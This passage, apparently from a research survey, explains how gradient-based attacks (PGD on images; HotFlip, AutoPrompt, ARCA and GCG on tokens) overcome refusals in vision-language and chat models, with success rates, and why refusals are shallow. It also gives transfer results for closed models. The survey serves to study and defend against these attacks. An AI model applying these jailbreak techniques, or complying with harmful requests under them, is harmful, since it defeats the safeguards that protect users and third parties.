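The effect varied by type of harm. At ε = 64/255, attacks on identity groups became about six times as common, rising from 2.7% to 15.9%, and threats became about three times as common. Sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2% to 16.9%. The image therefore did more than make the model repeat its 66 sentences, but it increased the kind of harm they contained more than other kinds.

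The first row of the table is the baseline for all of these rates. MiniGPT-4 complied with half of the requests about violence and crime even with an unaltered image, so the attack weakened refusals that were already weak. Its language model, Vicuna, had learned to refuse by imitating collected ChatGPT conversations. InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna, behaved similarly, with toxic continuations rising from 34.2% to 61.3%.

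Of the three models, a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat is the best test of whether PGD can undo safety training, because Meta had trained that language model with RLHF as well as instruction tuning. Its rate without an attack was 9.2%, and the attack raised it to 52.3%. This was the largest rise of the three, although the model remained the least toxic under attack. For each model, Qi and colleagues report the best result among their four images, which slightly overstates the attack's effectiveness.

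### Newer models

All of these models date from 2023, and newer encoders and safety training have since appeared. Most white-box results on later models measure whether an altered image makes the model misread a picture, which is easier to score than whether the model stops refusing. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), open models gave the attacker's chosen false description from about 2% to more than 45% of the time, depending on the model.

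A low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the search was weak, and the published figures for LLaVA-1.5 show how hard it is to tell which. Fox and colleagues attacked the 13-billion-parameter version on 500 questions about images. Its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 80.4% at ε = 2/255 and to 76.8% at ε = 16/255. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, attacked the same model on questions from the same collection and reduced its accuracy from 88.6% to 59.3% at ε = 2/255. That drop is almost three times as large as the one Fox and colleagues produced at a perturbation limit eight times higher.

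The search is the more likely explanation. Even when Fox and colleagues used a budget of 255/255, which lets every pixel take any value, the model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Their update rule raises a loss that depends on the image and the question but not on the correct answer, so the search may have had no clear target.

They also found that Llama 3.2 Vision, released by Meta in 2024, lost less accuracy than LLaVA at the larger budgets, but this is weak evidence that the model is robust. Its accuracy fell by 10.4 points at 4/255 but only 6.6 points at 16/255. Every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so a perfect search would lower accuracy at least as much at 16/255. The model's accuracy before the attack was also 42.8%, far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, and Fox and colleagues suspect a problem with their set-up.

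Malik and colleagues show the same dependence within one study. At ε = 8/255, a single run of a PGD variant cut the average accuracy of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model on four sets of questions from 54.6% to 12.5%. Accuracy fell to zero when they ran separate attacks to steer the model away from each of several correct answers, and attacked again wherever it still answered correctly. When they instead aimed for a specific false caption, the model produced it almost every time.

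The results are more mixed against models from 2025. Xu and colleagues applied one attack to several models and tested how well they answered questions and named the object in synthetic test pictures. Under attack, the older and smaller LLaVA-1.5 answered 47.2% of the questions correctly, InternVL3 69.6% and Ovis2 88.0%. However, InternVL3 named only 25.8% of the objects correctly and Ovis2 only 39.6%. A model may therefore answer most questions about an attacked picture correctly but still fail to name the object in it.

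*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that PGD images overcame refusals in 50% to 70% of attempts on Qwen2.5-VL, released in early 2025, and LLaVA-OneVision, from 2024. Both models are about two years newer than MiniGPT-4, and neither had an added defence in these tests. Other jailbreaks, taken from two public collections, succeeded against the same models in 25% to 40% of attempts.

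*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) reports higher success rates for adversarial images against a slightly older model, Qwen2-VL, averaging 90.5% and ranging from 78% to 98% across five categories of attack. The images were used for prompt injection, which may not involve anything the model would refuse, so these figures do not measure how often the images overcome refusals.

All of these are open models, since PGD needs the weights, and none has more than 13 billion parameters.

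## Replacing text tokens with the help of gradients

PGD's small steps do not work on text because an attacker has to replace whole tokens. Text attacks therefore use the gradient mainly to guess which replacements are worth trying, and most of them descend from HotFlip, a 2017 method. These attacks apply to both VLMs and text-only models. MiniGPT-4, for example, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, and Qi and colleagues note that without an image MiniGPT-4 is identical to Vicuna.

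### Why gradient descent fails on tokens

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews positive or negative and represents each word by an embedding of two numbers. "Warm" is (1, 0), "loud" is (0, 1) and "mild" is (0.5, 0.5). The classifier gives "a warm film" a probability p of 22% of being negative. An attacker who wants the label "negative" tries to lower the loss −log p, which starts at 1.5. Its gradient with respect to the embedding of "warm" is (0.8, −0.4), so the loss falls if the first number decreases or the second increases.

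One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1, moves the embedding from (1, 0) to (0.92, 0.04). The classifier can compute an output for this vector, but it isn't the embedding of any word. Rounding it to the nearest word gives "warm" again. A longer step might end closer to a different word, but the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) distinguishes discrete tokens, which are entries in the vocabulary, from soft tokens, which can be any vector in the embedding space. An attacker can optimise soft tokens by gradient descent, much like an image. Researchers use them as an upper limit on what discrete tokens could achieve.

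Some methods optimise a continuous version of the text and convert it to real tokens at the end. One of them, PEZ, computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens and applies it to the continuous version. Another, GBDA, gives every position a probability for each token in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities. Neither has worked well against chat models.

### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, dispensed with the small step. Their method considers a complete replacement and estimates how much the loss would change if the gradient stayed the same all the way from the old token to the new one:

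ΔL ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens, and g is the gradient at e_old. Replacing "warm" with "loud" changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the estimate is −1 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.4) = −1.2. Replacing it with "mild" changes the embedding by (−0.5, 0.5), which gives −0.6, so HotFlip would choose "loud".

The attacker can get the estimates for the whole vocabulary at once. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2026) that looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding table by a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. For the toy classifier, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has three entries: 0.8 for "warm", −0.4 for "loud" and 0.2 for "mild". Subtracting the entry for the current word, "warm", from the other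 two gives the same estimates as before, −1.2 for "loud" and −0.6 for "mild".

To find the best single replacement in a 20-token text by trial and error, an attacker with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would have to run the model about 600,000 times. HotFlip needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, but it only estimates the effect of each replacement.

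In the toy classifier the estimate picks the wrong word. Suppose the actual loss for a word with embedding (a, b) is

L = 0.7 + 0.8a − 0.4b + b²

At "warm", where b is 0, the last term contributes nothing to the gradient, so the estimate ignores it.

| Word | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual loss | Actual change | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | (1, 0) | – | 1.50 | – | 22% |
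| loud | (0, 1) | −1.2 | 1.30 | −0.20 | 27% |
| mild | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.6 | 1.15 | −0.35 | 32% |

"Mild" is the better choice, although its estimate was only half as large as the one for "loud". The estimate is off by 1.0 for "loud" and by 0.25 for "mild", whose embedding is half as far from that of "warm". An attacker using PGD can shorten the steps until the gradient is accurate enough, but can't do this when replacing tokens, because the distance between two embeddings is fixed.

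Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip mainly on a classifier that reads news articles letter by letter and assigns each to one of four topics. To make it choose the wrong topic, they looked for the letter changes that would raise the loss most. They combined several changes using beam search, which keeps the best partly altered texts at each stage and continues from them. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. When they required 50% confidence, it changed 4.2% of the letters on average. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

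Whole words were harder to replace, because a new word can change what a sentence means. For example, turning "good" into "bad" in a film review should change the label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and excluded very common words. Under these rules, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changes, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. A malicious user of a chatbot doesn't face this difficulty, because they can add any tokens to a request, including nonsense, as long as the request stays intelligible.

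The estimate also has defensive uses. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning, to find the word changes that would make the text least useful for training an unauthorised copy.

### From universal triggers to ARCA

HotFlip altered one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short sequence of tokens that would work in front of any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples and chose the replacements that lowered the average loss. They also tried projected gradient descent, but found that HotFlip's estimate reached a solution faster.

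In one test, three added words reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy falling from 46% with one word to 13% with ten. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that would make it write racist text after ordinary openings. The search needed only thirty hostile sentences and worked about as well without any sample user inputs. Qi and colleagues later took a similar approach with images, using 66 sentences. In a task where a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, the most effective trigger words reflected known biases in the training examples.

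*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dealt with the problem in the toy example, where the wrong word had the best estimate. It used the gradient only to shortlist replacements for one position, then ran the model on each and kept the best. With both "loud" and "mild" on the shortlist, this check would have shown that "mild" lowers the loss more. Wallace and colleagues had already compared the actual losses of candidates in their beam search, but in *AutoPrompt* the shortlist and the check became the whole method. Shortlisting takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, so most of the computation goes into checking.

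Shin and colleagues developed AutoPrompt to find out what language models had learned before being trained for a particular task, not to attack them. They suspected that poorly worded human prompts were hiding some of this knowledge. The words AutoPrompt chose often made no sense to a reader, but they drew the correct fact from a model 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier prompts. On film reviews, they raised one model's accuracy from 85.2% with a handwritten prompt to 91.4%.

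ARCA is designed to make the estimate itself more accurate. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) point out that HotFlip's estimate gets worse the further the replacement token is from the current one. ARCA puts several random tokens into the position, computes the gradient at each one and uses the average instead of the gradient at the current token. With all three words in the toy example, the average gradient would be (0.8, 0.6). The estimate for "loud" would then be −0.2, which is exactly right, and the estimate for "mild" would be −0.1.

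The ranking would still be wrong. "Mild" lies halfway between the other two words, so any estimate of this kind puts its loss halfway between theirs and can never rank it as the best of the three. ARCA therefore also runs the model on a shortlist before choosing.

Jones and colleagues built ARCA to find unwanted behaviour before a model's release. It can search for a prompt and an output together by changing the tokens of both. For example, they looked for French prompts that a model would continue in English, without having to choose the English words in advance.

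### Problems with a known solution

Carlini and colleagues considered ARCA the strongest of these methods and used it to test whether text could overcome safety training. They gave each model an ordinary conversation from a public collection and used ARCA to choose up to 30 tokens to add to the user's part, either before or after the question. They aimed to make the model's reply include a toxic word or phrase of one to three tokens.

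| Model | Safety training | Success, tokens before the question | Success, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA, tuned for chat | None | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | Instruction tuning | 6% | 8% |

GBDA did worse in every case and reached at most 1% on Vicuna. With the tokens before the question (middle row), ARCA did no better against LLaMA, which had no safety training, than against Vicuna. At least in that position, the low rates are probably due more to the weakness of the attack than to the model's safety training.

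Part of the difficulty comes from the chat format. The software puts a marker between the user's message and the model's reply, and the attacker cannot change this marker. In Jones and colleagues' own experiments, ARCA controlled every token before the output, but it still succeeded less than 40% of the time when trying to make GPT-2 produce a toxic phrase.

To tell whether an attack fails because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, Carlini and colleagues used their GPT-2 problems with known solutions. They built these from Wikipedia openings that the model nearly always continues with the same token. For instance, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but it may write a closing bracket instead if the text before "Barack" contains an opening bracket. They tried up to a million token sequences in front of each opening and found rare ones that changed the next token.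 The attack then had to find any sequence that would produce the same unusual continuation.

The target tokens were harmless, and only about one sequence in a million produced them. The tests were hard, but an ideal search would solve all of them. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. Carlini and colleagues then allowed the attacks more tokens than the known solutions needed, which should make a solution easier to find. ARCA solved 14.6% of the tests with twice as many tokens, 25.8% with five times as many, and 30.6% with ten times as many.

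ARCA missed most of the solutions known to exist, so its failures on Vicuna didn't show that Vicuna was safe. They didn't show that it was unsafe either, because the tests with known solutions used only GPT-2, where trying a million sequences was feasible. Carlini and colleagues argued that an attack too weak for GPT-2 was unlikely to do better on a model with safety training. They added that the methods mostly succeed at the tasks they were designed for, and that controlling a chatbot's answer from a distance is harder.

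From this they conjectured that a better text attack might produce harmful output from a model with safety training. Their argument rested on the weakness of existing searches and on their own success with images, which had produced the chosen phrase in every trial. Those images proved that some input vectors can make the language model produce harmful output. But an image vector doesn't have to match any token, so the vectors that worked could have lain in regions that no text can reach. In June 2023, it was not yet known whether ordinary tokens could have the same effect.

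### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a suffix of adversarial tokens to a request and changes it one token at a time. GCG is similar to AutoPrompt, which picks one position and checks the shortlisted replacements for it. GCG instead shortlists replacements for every position, runs the model on a random sample of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It can therefore find a good replacement at any position in each round.

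The study compared the two methods on Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, each with seven billion parameters, and gave both methods the same number of tokens and rounds. In the first task, the model had to produce a given harmful text word for word. In the second, it had to make a reasonable attempt at a harmful request, with a new suffix for each request. In the third, the researchers optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others.

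| Task | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2 Chat, AutoPrompt | Llama 2 Chat, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix for 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

PEZ and GBDA, the two methods that start from continuous vectors or probabilities, did not produce the exact text once on either model.

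These results confirmed the conjecture, since discrete tokens had now overcome the safety training of both models. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the better search. Carlini and colleagues' attack had to work inside an existing conversation, while in the exact-text test the adversarial tokens could fill the user's whole message. But the texts to be produced were also longer, averaging 16 tokens instead of one to three. In the second task, AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, got Vicuna to comply with harmful requests in 95% of cases, so the older search was already sufficient for that model once the task was set up this way. GCG improved on AutoPrompt mainly in the exact-text task and on Llama 2 Chat, which had more thorough safety training.

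The last two rows also suggest that GCG misses solutions. On Llama 2 Chat, a single suffix worked on 84% of new requests, but GCG found a suffix for only 56% of requests when it searched for each one separately. If the two sets of requests were about equally hard, then for at least 28 in every 100 requests, a working suffix existed but the separate search didn't find it. As with ARCA, a failed GCG search is weak evidence that a model is robust.

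One reason may be that token searches get stuck more easily than PGD. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on small image classifiers from many starting points, the runs ended with nearly the same loss. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to look for texts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside a language model, to learn what that direction represents. Whether GCG succeeded depended heavily on the starting text, and parallel searches often ended with very different losses. Their task differs from jailbreaking, but the search method is the same.

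How well tokens can control a model also depends on the behaviour. Akar used a modified version of GCG to look for suffixes that have the same effect as editing a model's internal activations directly. Suffixes that made the model answer in German matched the direct edit almost perfectly. Suffixes aimed at refusals usually removed the typical refusal phrases, but succeeded only partly when a stricter classifier judged the answers.

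GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, which filters can look for, and they may not work on models with hidden weights. Work from 2026 has made token search more efficient. For instance, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the gradient instead of computing it.

### Text and images compared

Qi and colleagues compared a text attack with their image attack on the same model. They replaced the image with 32 adversarial tokens, the same length as an image's input in MiniGPT-4, and allowed the text to be nonsense. They searched for the tokens with AutoPrompt's method, using the same 66 hostile sentences, loss and number of rounds as in the image attack.

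The text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack. PGD needs only one gradient per round to change every pixel value. A token search also computes a gradient each round, but then has to run the model on a list of candidates to choose a single replacement.

Despite the extra computation, the text lowered the loss less than any of the images did, including the one limited to ε = 16/255. With the adversarial text, 54.8% of MiniGPT-4's continuations were toxic, compared with 34.8% for an unaltered photograph and up to 67.2% for an adversarial image. However, the image limited to 16/255 reached only 53.6%, so on this measure the text did about as well as an image with barely visible changes. The two were also close under a second scoring program, at 49.2% for the text and 46.4% for that image.

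Results on the 40 harmful instructions were less even. The text raised the success rate for attacks on identity groups from 26.2% to 58.5%, and for disinformation from 48.9% to 68.9%, ten points higher than with the image at 16/255. But for violence and crime the rate fell from 50.1% to 24.0%, although every adversarial image had raised it to at least 80%. The 66 sentences contain no violence, so a text that makes the model more likely to produce them won't necessarily make it more likely to help with a crime. Part of the fall may also be due to the lack of a photograph in the text attack, since the baseline runs included one.

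Qi and colleagues did not claim that attacking through images will always be easier. They had no theoretical argument for this, and expected that better token searches might narrow the gap. GCG appeared soon after the first version of their paper, and on Llama 2 Chat it was far more successful than the search they had used. Their figures only compare PGD with a text method from 2020, on one model. Text attacks will probably still need more computation than image attacks, because GCG also has to run the model on many candidates in every round.

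An attacker can also manipulate the image and the text together, as in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026).

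## Why refusals give way to optimised inputs

PGD and GCG find inputs that overcome refusals, but their success doesn't explain why such inputs exist. Some explanations focus on the first few words of a model's answer, others on the similarity between optimising an input and retraining a model, and others on the signals inside the model that lead to a refusal. These explanations are compatible, but some have much stronger evidence than others. Most of the evidence comes from text-only models.

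### The opening words of an answer

Text that begins with an apology and "I cannot" rarely goes on to give the requested help. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training relies heavily on this pattern. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, and 96.1% of its answers began with one of two stock phrases.

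They then tested the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. The same words reduced the rate for Google's Gemma base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making a refusal's opening words more likely.

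Safety training that changes only how an answer opens leaves the model able to produce the rest of a harmful answer. Suppose a base model opens with agreement half the time, and after such an opening it goes on to comply 80% of the time, so it complies with 40% of harmful requests. If training lowers the first figure to 0.1% and doesn't change the second, the model complies with only 0.08% of requests and looks safe. But an input that raises the first figure back to 50% also brings compliance back to 40%. Suffix attacks usually aim only for an agreeable opening, which is easier to optimise for than a complete answer.

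Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that chat models and their base versions assigned to each token of harmful answers. As predicted, the probabilities differed far more for the first few tokens than for later ones. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens the figure rose to 57.0%. The opening therefore strongly affects whether the model gives a harmful answer, but doesn't fully determine it.

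The reason training concentrates on the opening is less certain. Qi and colleagues point to the training examples. People who write example answers don't normally start to help with a crime and then refuse, and a model that always refuses from the first word is never penalised for what it would have written later. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, the push on the score of each correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is therefore 19 times as large for a token with p = 0.05 as for one with p = 0.95. A base model gives the opening of a refusal a low probability, but it gives the later words a high probability once the opening is in place, so they contribute little to the training.

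Lyu and colleagues prove this for the start of training and for an idealised model in which p approaches 1 at later tokens. In the two Llama base models they measured, p rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, so the effect is probably weaker in real models than in the proof. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the imbalance to token order, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive a training signal from many parts of the loss.

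If the opening of an answer is the weak point, training a model to recover from a bad opening should make it more robust. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 Chat further on 256 examples that begin as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. After this training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 57.0% to 4.5% when the first forty tokens of a harmful answer were supplied. GCG's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. These results are good evidence that shallow training helps suffixes succeed, but they also suggest that it isn't the only cause, because GCG still worked about four times as often as a supplied opening. One possible reason is that a suffix stays in the model's context throughout the answer and can influence every token.

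The explanation supports training that affects the whole answer. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can start complying even in the middle of a long refusal, so they want models to learn to recover at any point. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety. On harmful requests, the trained model's probabilities differ from the base model's throughout the reasoning and the answer, while on ordinary requests they hardly differ. This comparison shows where training changed the model, but doesn't measure how well it resists an attack. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety decision early but replaces the stock phrase with a written assessment of the request, followed by an explicit decision.

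### An optimised input as a small retraining

The explanation based on an answer's opening words fits Carlini and colleagues' images well, because they optimised those images for the beginning of an answer. It fits Qi and colleagues' universal images of 2023 less directly, because they optimised those for 66 hostile sentences. The effect still spread to requests for disinformation and violence.

Qi and colleagues modelled the attack on prompt tuning and considered the two "technically identical", but the breadth of the effect still surprised them. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) describes prompt tuning as training a few input vectors placed in front of the text. With enough good examples, these vectors can adapt the model to a new task almost as well as retraining its weights. The attack replaces the task examples with hostile sentences and the trained vectors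 with an image.

The mathematical procedure is the same, but the idea that the image puts the model into a general "jailbroken mode" is a conjecture, supported mainly by how widely the effect spread. The researchers didn't compare the image's effect with that of retraining the model's weights on the same sentences. Their text attack used the same sentences but had a narrower effect, so the examples alone don't determine how an attack generalises.

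In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied what an optimised input can achieve on a much simpler problem. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a different coin for each sequence, so the networks learned to estimate each coin's bias from its earlier flips. After h heads in n flips, the best estimate of the probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The researchers then tried to adapt the networks to one particular coin by adding a short prefix to the sequence.

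Suppose a coin lands heads 20% of the time. A prefix of six flips gives an estimated chance of heads of 12.5% if it contains no heads and 25% if it contains one. No sequence of six flips gives 20%, although 48 flips with nine heads would. A prefix of continuous vectors avoids this problem because the vectors need not correspond to heads or tails. In the experiments, six such vectors led to the best possible predictions and outperformed every sequence of six real flips. An image likewise gives the language model vectors that no text could produce, which may be one reason image attacks are easier than text attacks.

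Genewein and colleagues also replaced the single coin with a random choice between two, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. No prefix could fully adapt the networks to this task, but retraining the weights could. The flips in a prefix are evidence about one coin, so adding more only narrows the network's estimate to a single bias. In theory, an input can select a behaviour the network has already learned but cannot add a substantially new one. In practice, this limit is less clear for continuous vectors, which could make even an untrained network predict coin flips well.

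A closer parallel to jailbreaks is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more generally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a model tends to behave worse on requests that it already represented as similar to the training examples before it was trained on them. The 2023 images had a similarly uneven effect, increasing attacks on identity groups much more than sexually explicit text. But emergent misalignment comes from changing a model's weights, so this research shows only that a small set of examples can have this kind of effect.

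If an optimised input mainly brings out what a model has already learned, developers should try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model as well as teach it to refuse. An input could then bypass the refusal without producing a useful answer. Removing knowledge would do little against insults or disinformation, which a model can compose from ordinary language.

### A refusal signal inside the model

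Other researchers have looked inside models for whatever produces a refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined activations, the vectors that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. They averaged the activations for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

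Suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r, the difference between these averages, is (4, 0), and the refusal signal lies entirely in the first number. Setting that number to zero turns (5, 2) into (0, 2), which removes the signal without affecting the second number. Adding r to a harmless request's (1, 3) gives (5, 3), and the model treats the request like a harmful one.

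Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations that affects refusal in all 13 open chat models they studied, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model warned that yoga could be dangerous. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the direction themselves and saw the models' behaviour change as a result.

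Arditi and colleagues then tested whether an adversarial suffix suppresses the same signal. In a small Qwen chat model, the signal was strong for 128 harmful requests and remained strong after they appended random tokens. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The parts of the model that contribute most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This fits the explanation well, but the test covered only one model and one suffix, and they don't claim to fully explain how suffixes work.

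*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks model activations into many separate features. When a model still refused a harmful request that had been reworded to look harmless, its refusal features were about as active as they were for the original wording. GCG failed against both models in the study, so the paper analyses suffixes from another collection.

A single direction probably doesn't fully explain refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. The directions differed clearly, but adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.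 Removing the direction for harmful requests left many other refusals in place. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features are specific to a topic or style.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies attacks that supply the opening of the answer and finds no single usable refusal direction in the models it examines. The best direction distinguished refusal from compliance with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and strengthening the refusal direction under a strong attack didn't restore any refusals. The analysis uses only 70 examples. Its setting also differs from that of Arditi and colleagues, who measured the signal just before the answer begins, so the signal may matter mostly for choosing the first words. If so, the internal signal and the opening words would be two parts of the same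 weakness.

A model may also recognise harm without refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research from 2025 that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal might catch these attacks even when the model complies.

Another possible defence is to give the model several independent refusal signals, so that an input has to suppress all of them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models this way. It also shows that several signals aren't enough if they depend on one another. With a simpler version of the training, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 97% as the researchers removed one refusal direction after another.

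VLMs have similar signals. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that suppressing these signals in three VLMs made the models answer ordinary image questions they had previously declined, and the answers usually matched the image. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether the same kind of signal can restore refusals. In 13 of 15 cases, a change along the refusal direction had a larger effect than a change of the same size in a random direction. This difference held in 11 cases after correction for the number of comparisons.

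### Where an altered image takes effect

An altered image can influence the language model only through the vectors it receives from the vision encoder. In June 2026, Malik and colleagues reported that the perturbation acts mainly by changing these visual features, before the language model processes them. They studied LLaVA with its standard CLIP encoder and compared the features of each attacked image with those of the original, measured after the projection layer. The average cosine similarity was only 0.53, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles, although each attacked image looked much like the original.

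Adding random noise to the attacked images raised the similarity to 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees, and considerably improved the model's captions and answers. The same noise moved the features of unaltered images much less. Malik and colleagues infer that the attack pushes an image's features into an unusual, unstable region, and that noise moves them part of the way back. With an encoder trained to resist such attacks, the similarity was about 0.95 before any noise was added, so the noise had little to correct.

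This favours defences that protect the encoder or clean the image before the encoder processes it. However, the feature measurements come from attacks that make a model misdescribe pictures or answer questions wrongly. A jailbreak also has to overcome a refusal, and the similarity figures don't show how the language model turns unusual features into a compliant answer. The features may weaken the refusal signal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites research in which that signal collapsed in a VLM's middle layers when image and text conflicted, but conflicting inputs aren't necessarily adversarial.

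Images can also affect refusals without any perturbation. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a blank image made models refuse less in some settings and more in others, in one case increasing refusals of harmless requests by 34.1 percentage points. The refusal rate shifted even in tests where the image came after the request. These models process their input in order, so the image couldn't have changed how they represented the request. The effect arose when later positions in the input drew on the image, and in three of the five models it reached the refusal signal before the answer began. A blank image contains no adversarial pattern for a stronger encoder to resist, so correcting this shift would require changing the language model or its training with images.

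## Whether attacks carry over to models with hidden weights

PGD and GCG need a model's weights, which most companies keep secret for their commercial models. An attacker can instead optimise an input on an open surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a different model. Images altered to produce a false description often transfer, but jailbreak images rarely do. Researchers disagree about how often text suffixes transfer.

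### Why researchers expected transfer

The first evidence that attacks carry over came from image classifiers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues altered images to fool one network, and some of those images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found small changes that each made a classifier mislabel most photographs they were added to. The same changes also worked well on other networks.

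The toy classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s shows when an attack carries over to another model. Shifting each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 against the sign of its weight lowered the total from 1.0 to −0.57 and turned a "3" into a "7". Suppose a second classifier gives the original image the same total, but its weights match the signs of the first classifier's at 90% of the pixels. The altered image lowers the second total at about 706 pixels and raises it at about 78, for a net fall of 1.25, which is enough to change the label to "7" as well. At 75% agreement the fall is 0.78 and the classification stays "3". At 50% the changes cancel out. Transfer therefore requires the two models to have learned similar things, as classifiers trained on similar photographs often have.

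Earlier results with text were a second reason to expect jailbreak images to transfer. The GCG study of 2023 reported that suffixes made on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, and VLMs process text as well as images.

### An early positive result

Qi and colleagues tested their universal images on models other than those they had used to make them. The table gives the share of toxic continuations on the same 1,225 text openings, again for the best of four images.

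| Image made on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

An adversarial image made using MiniGPT-4 was almost as effective against InstructBLIP as one made using InstructBLIP itself. Against LLaVA, images made using MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs only from 9.2% to 17.9%.

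The components the models share probably explain much of this. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use the same language model, Vicuna, and the same kind of vision encoder. Images transferred between these two achieved 54% of the increase from a direct attack in one direction and 86% in the other. LLaVA uses a different encoder and language model, Llama 2 Chat. In the four pairings that involve it, transferred images achieved between 20% and 45% of the direct increase.

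### More than forty models and hardly any transfer

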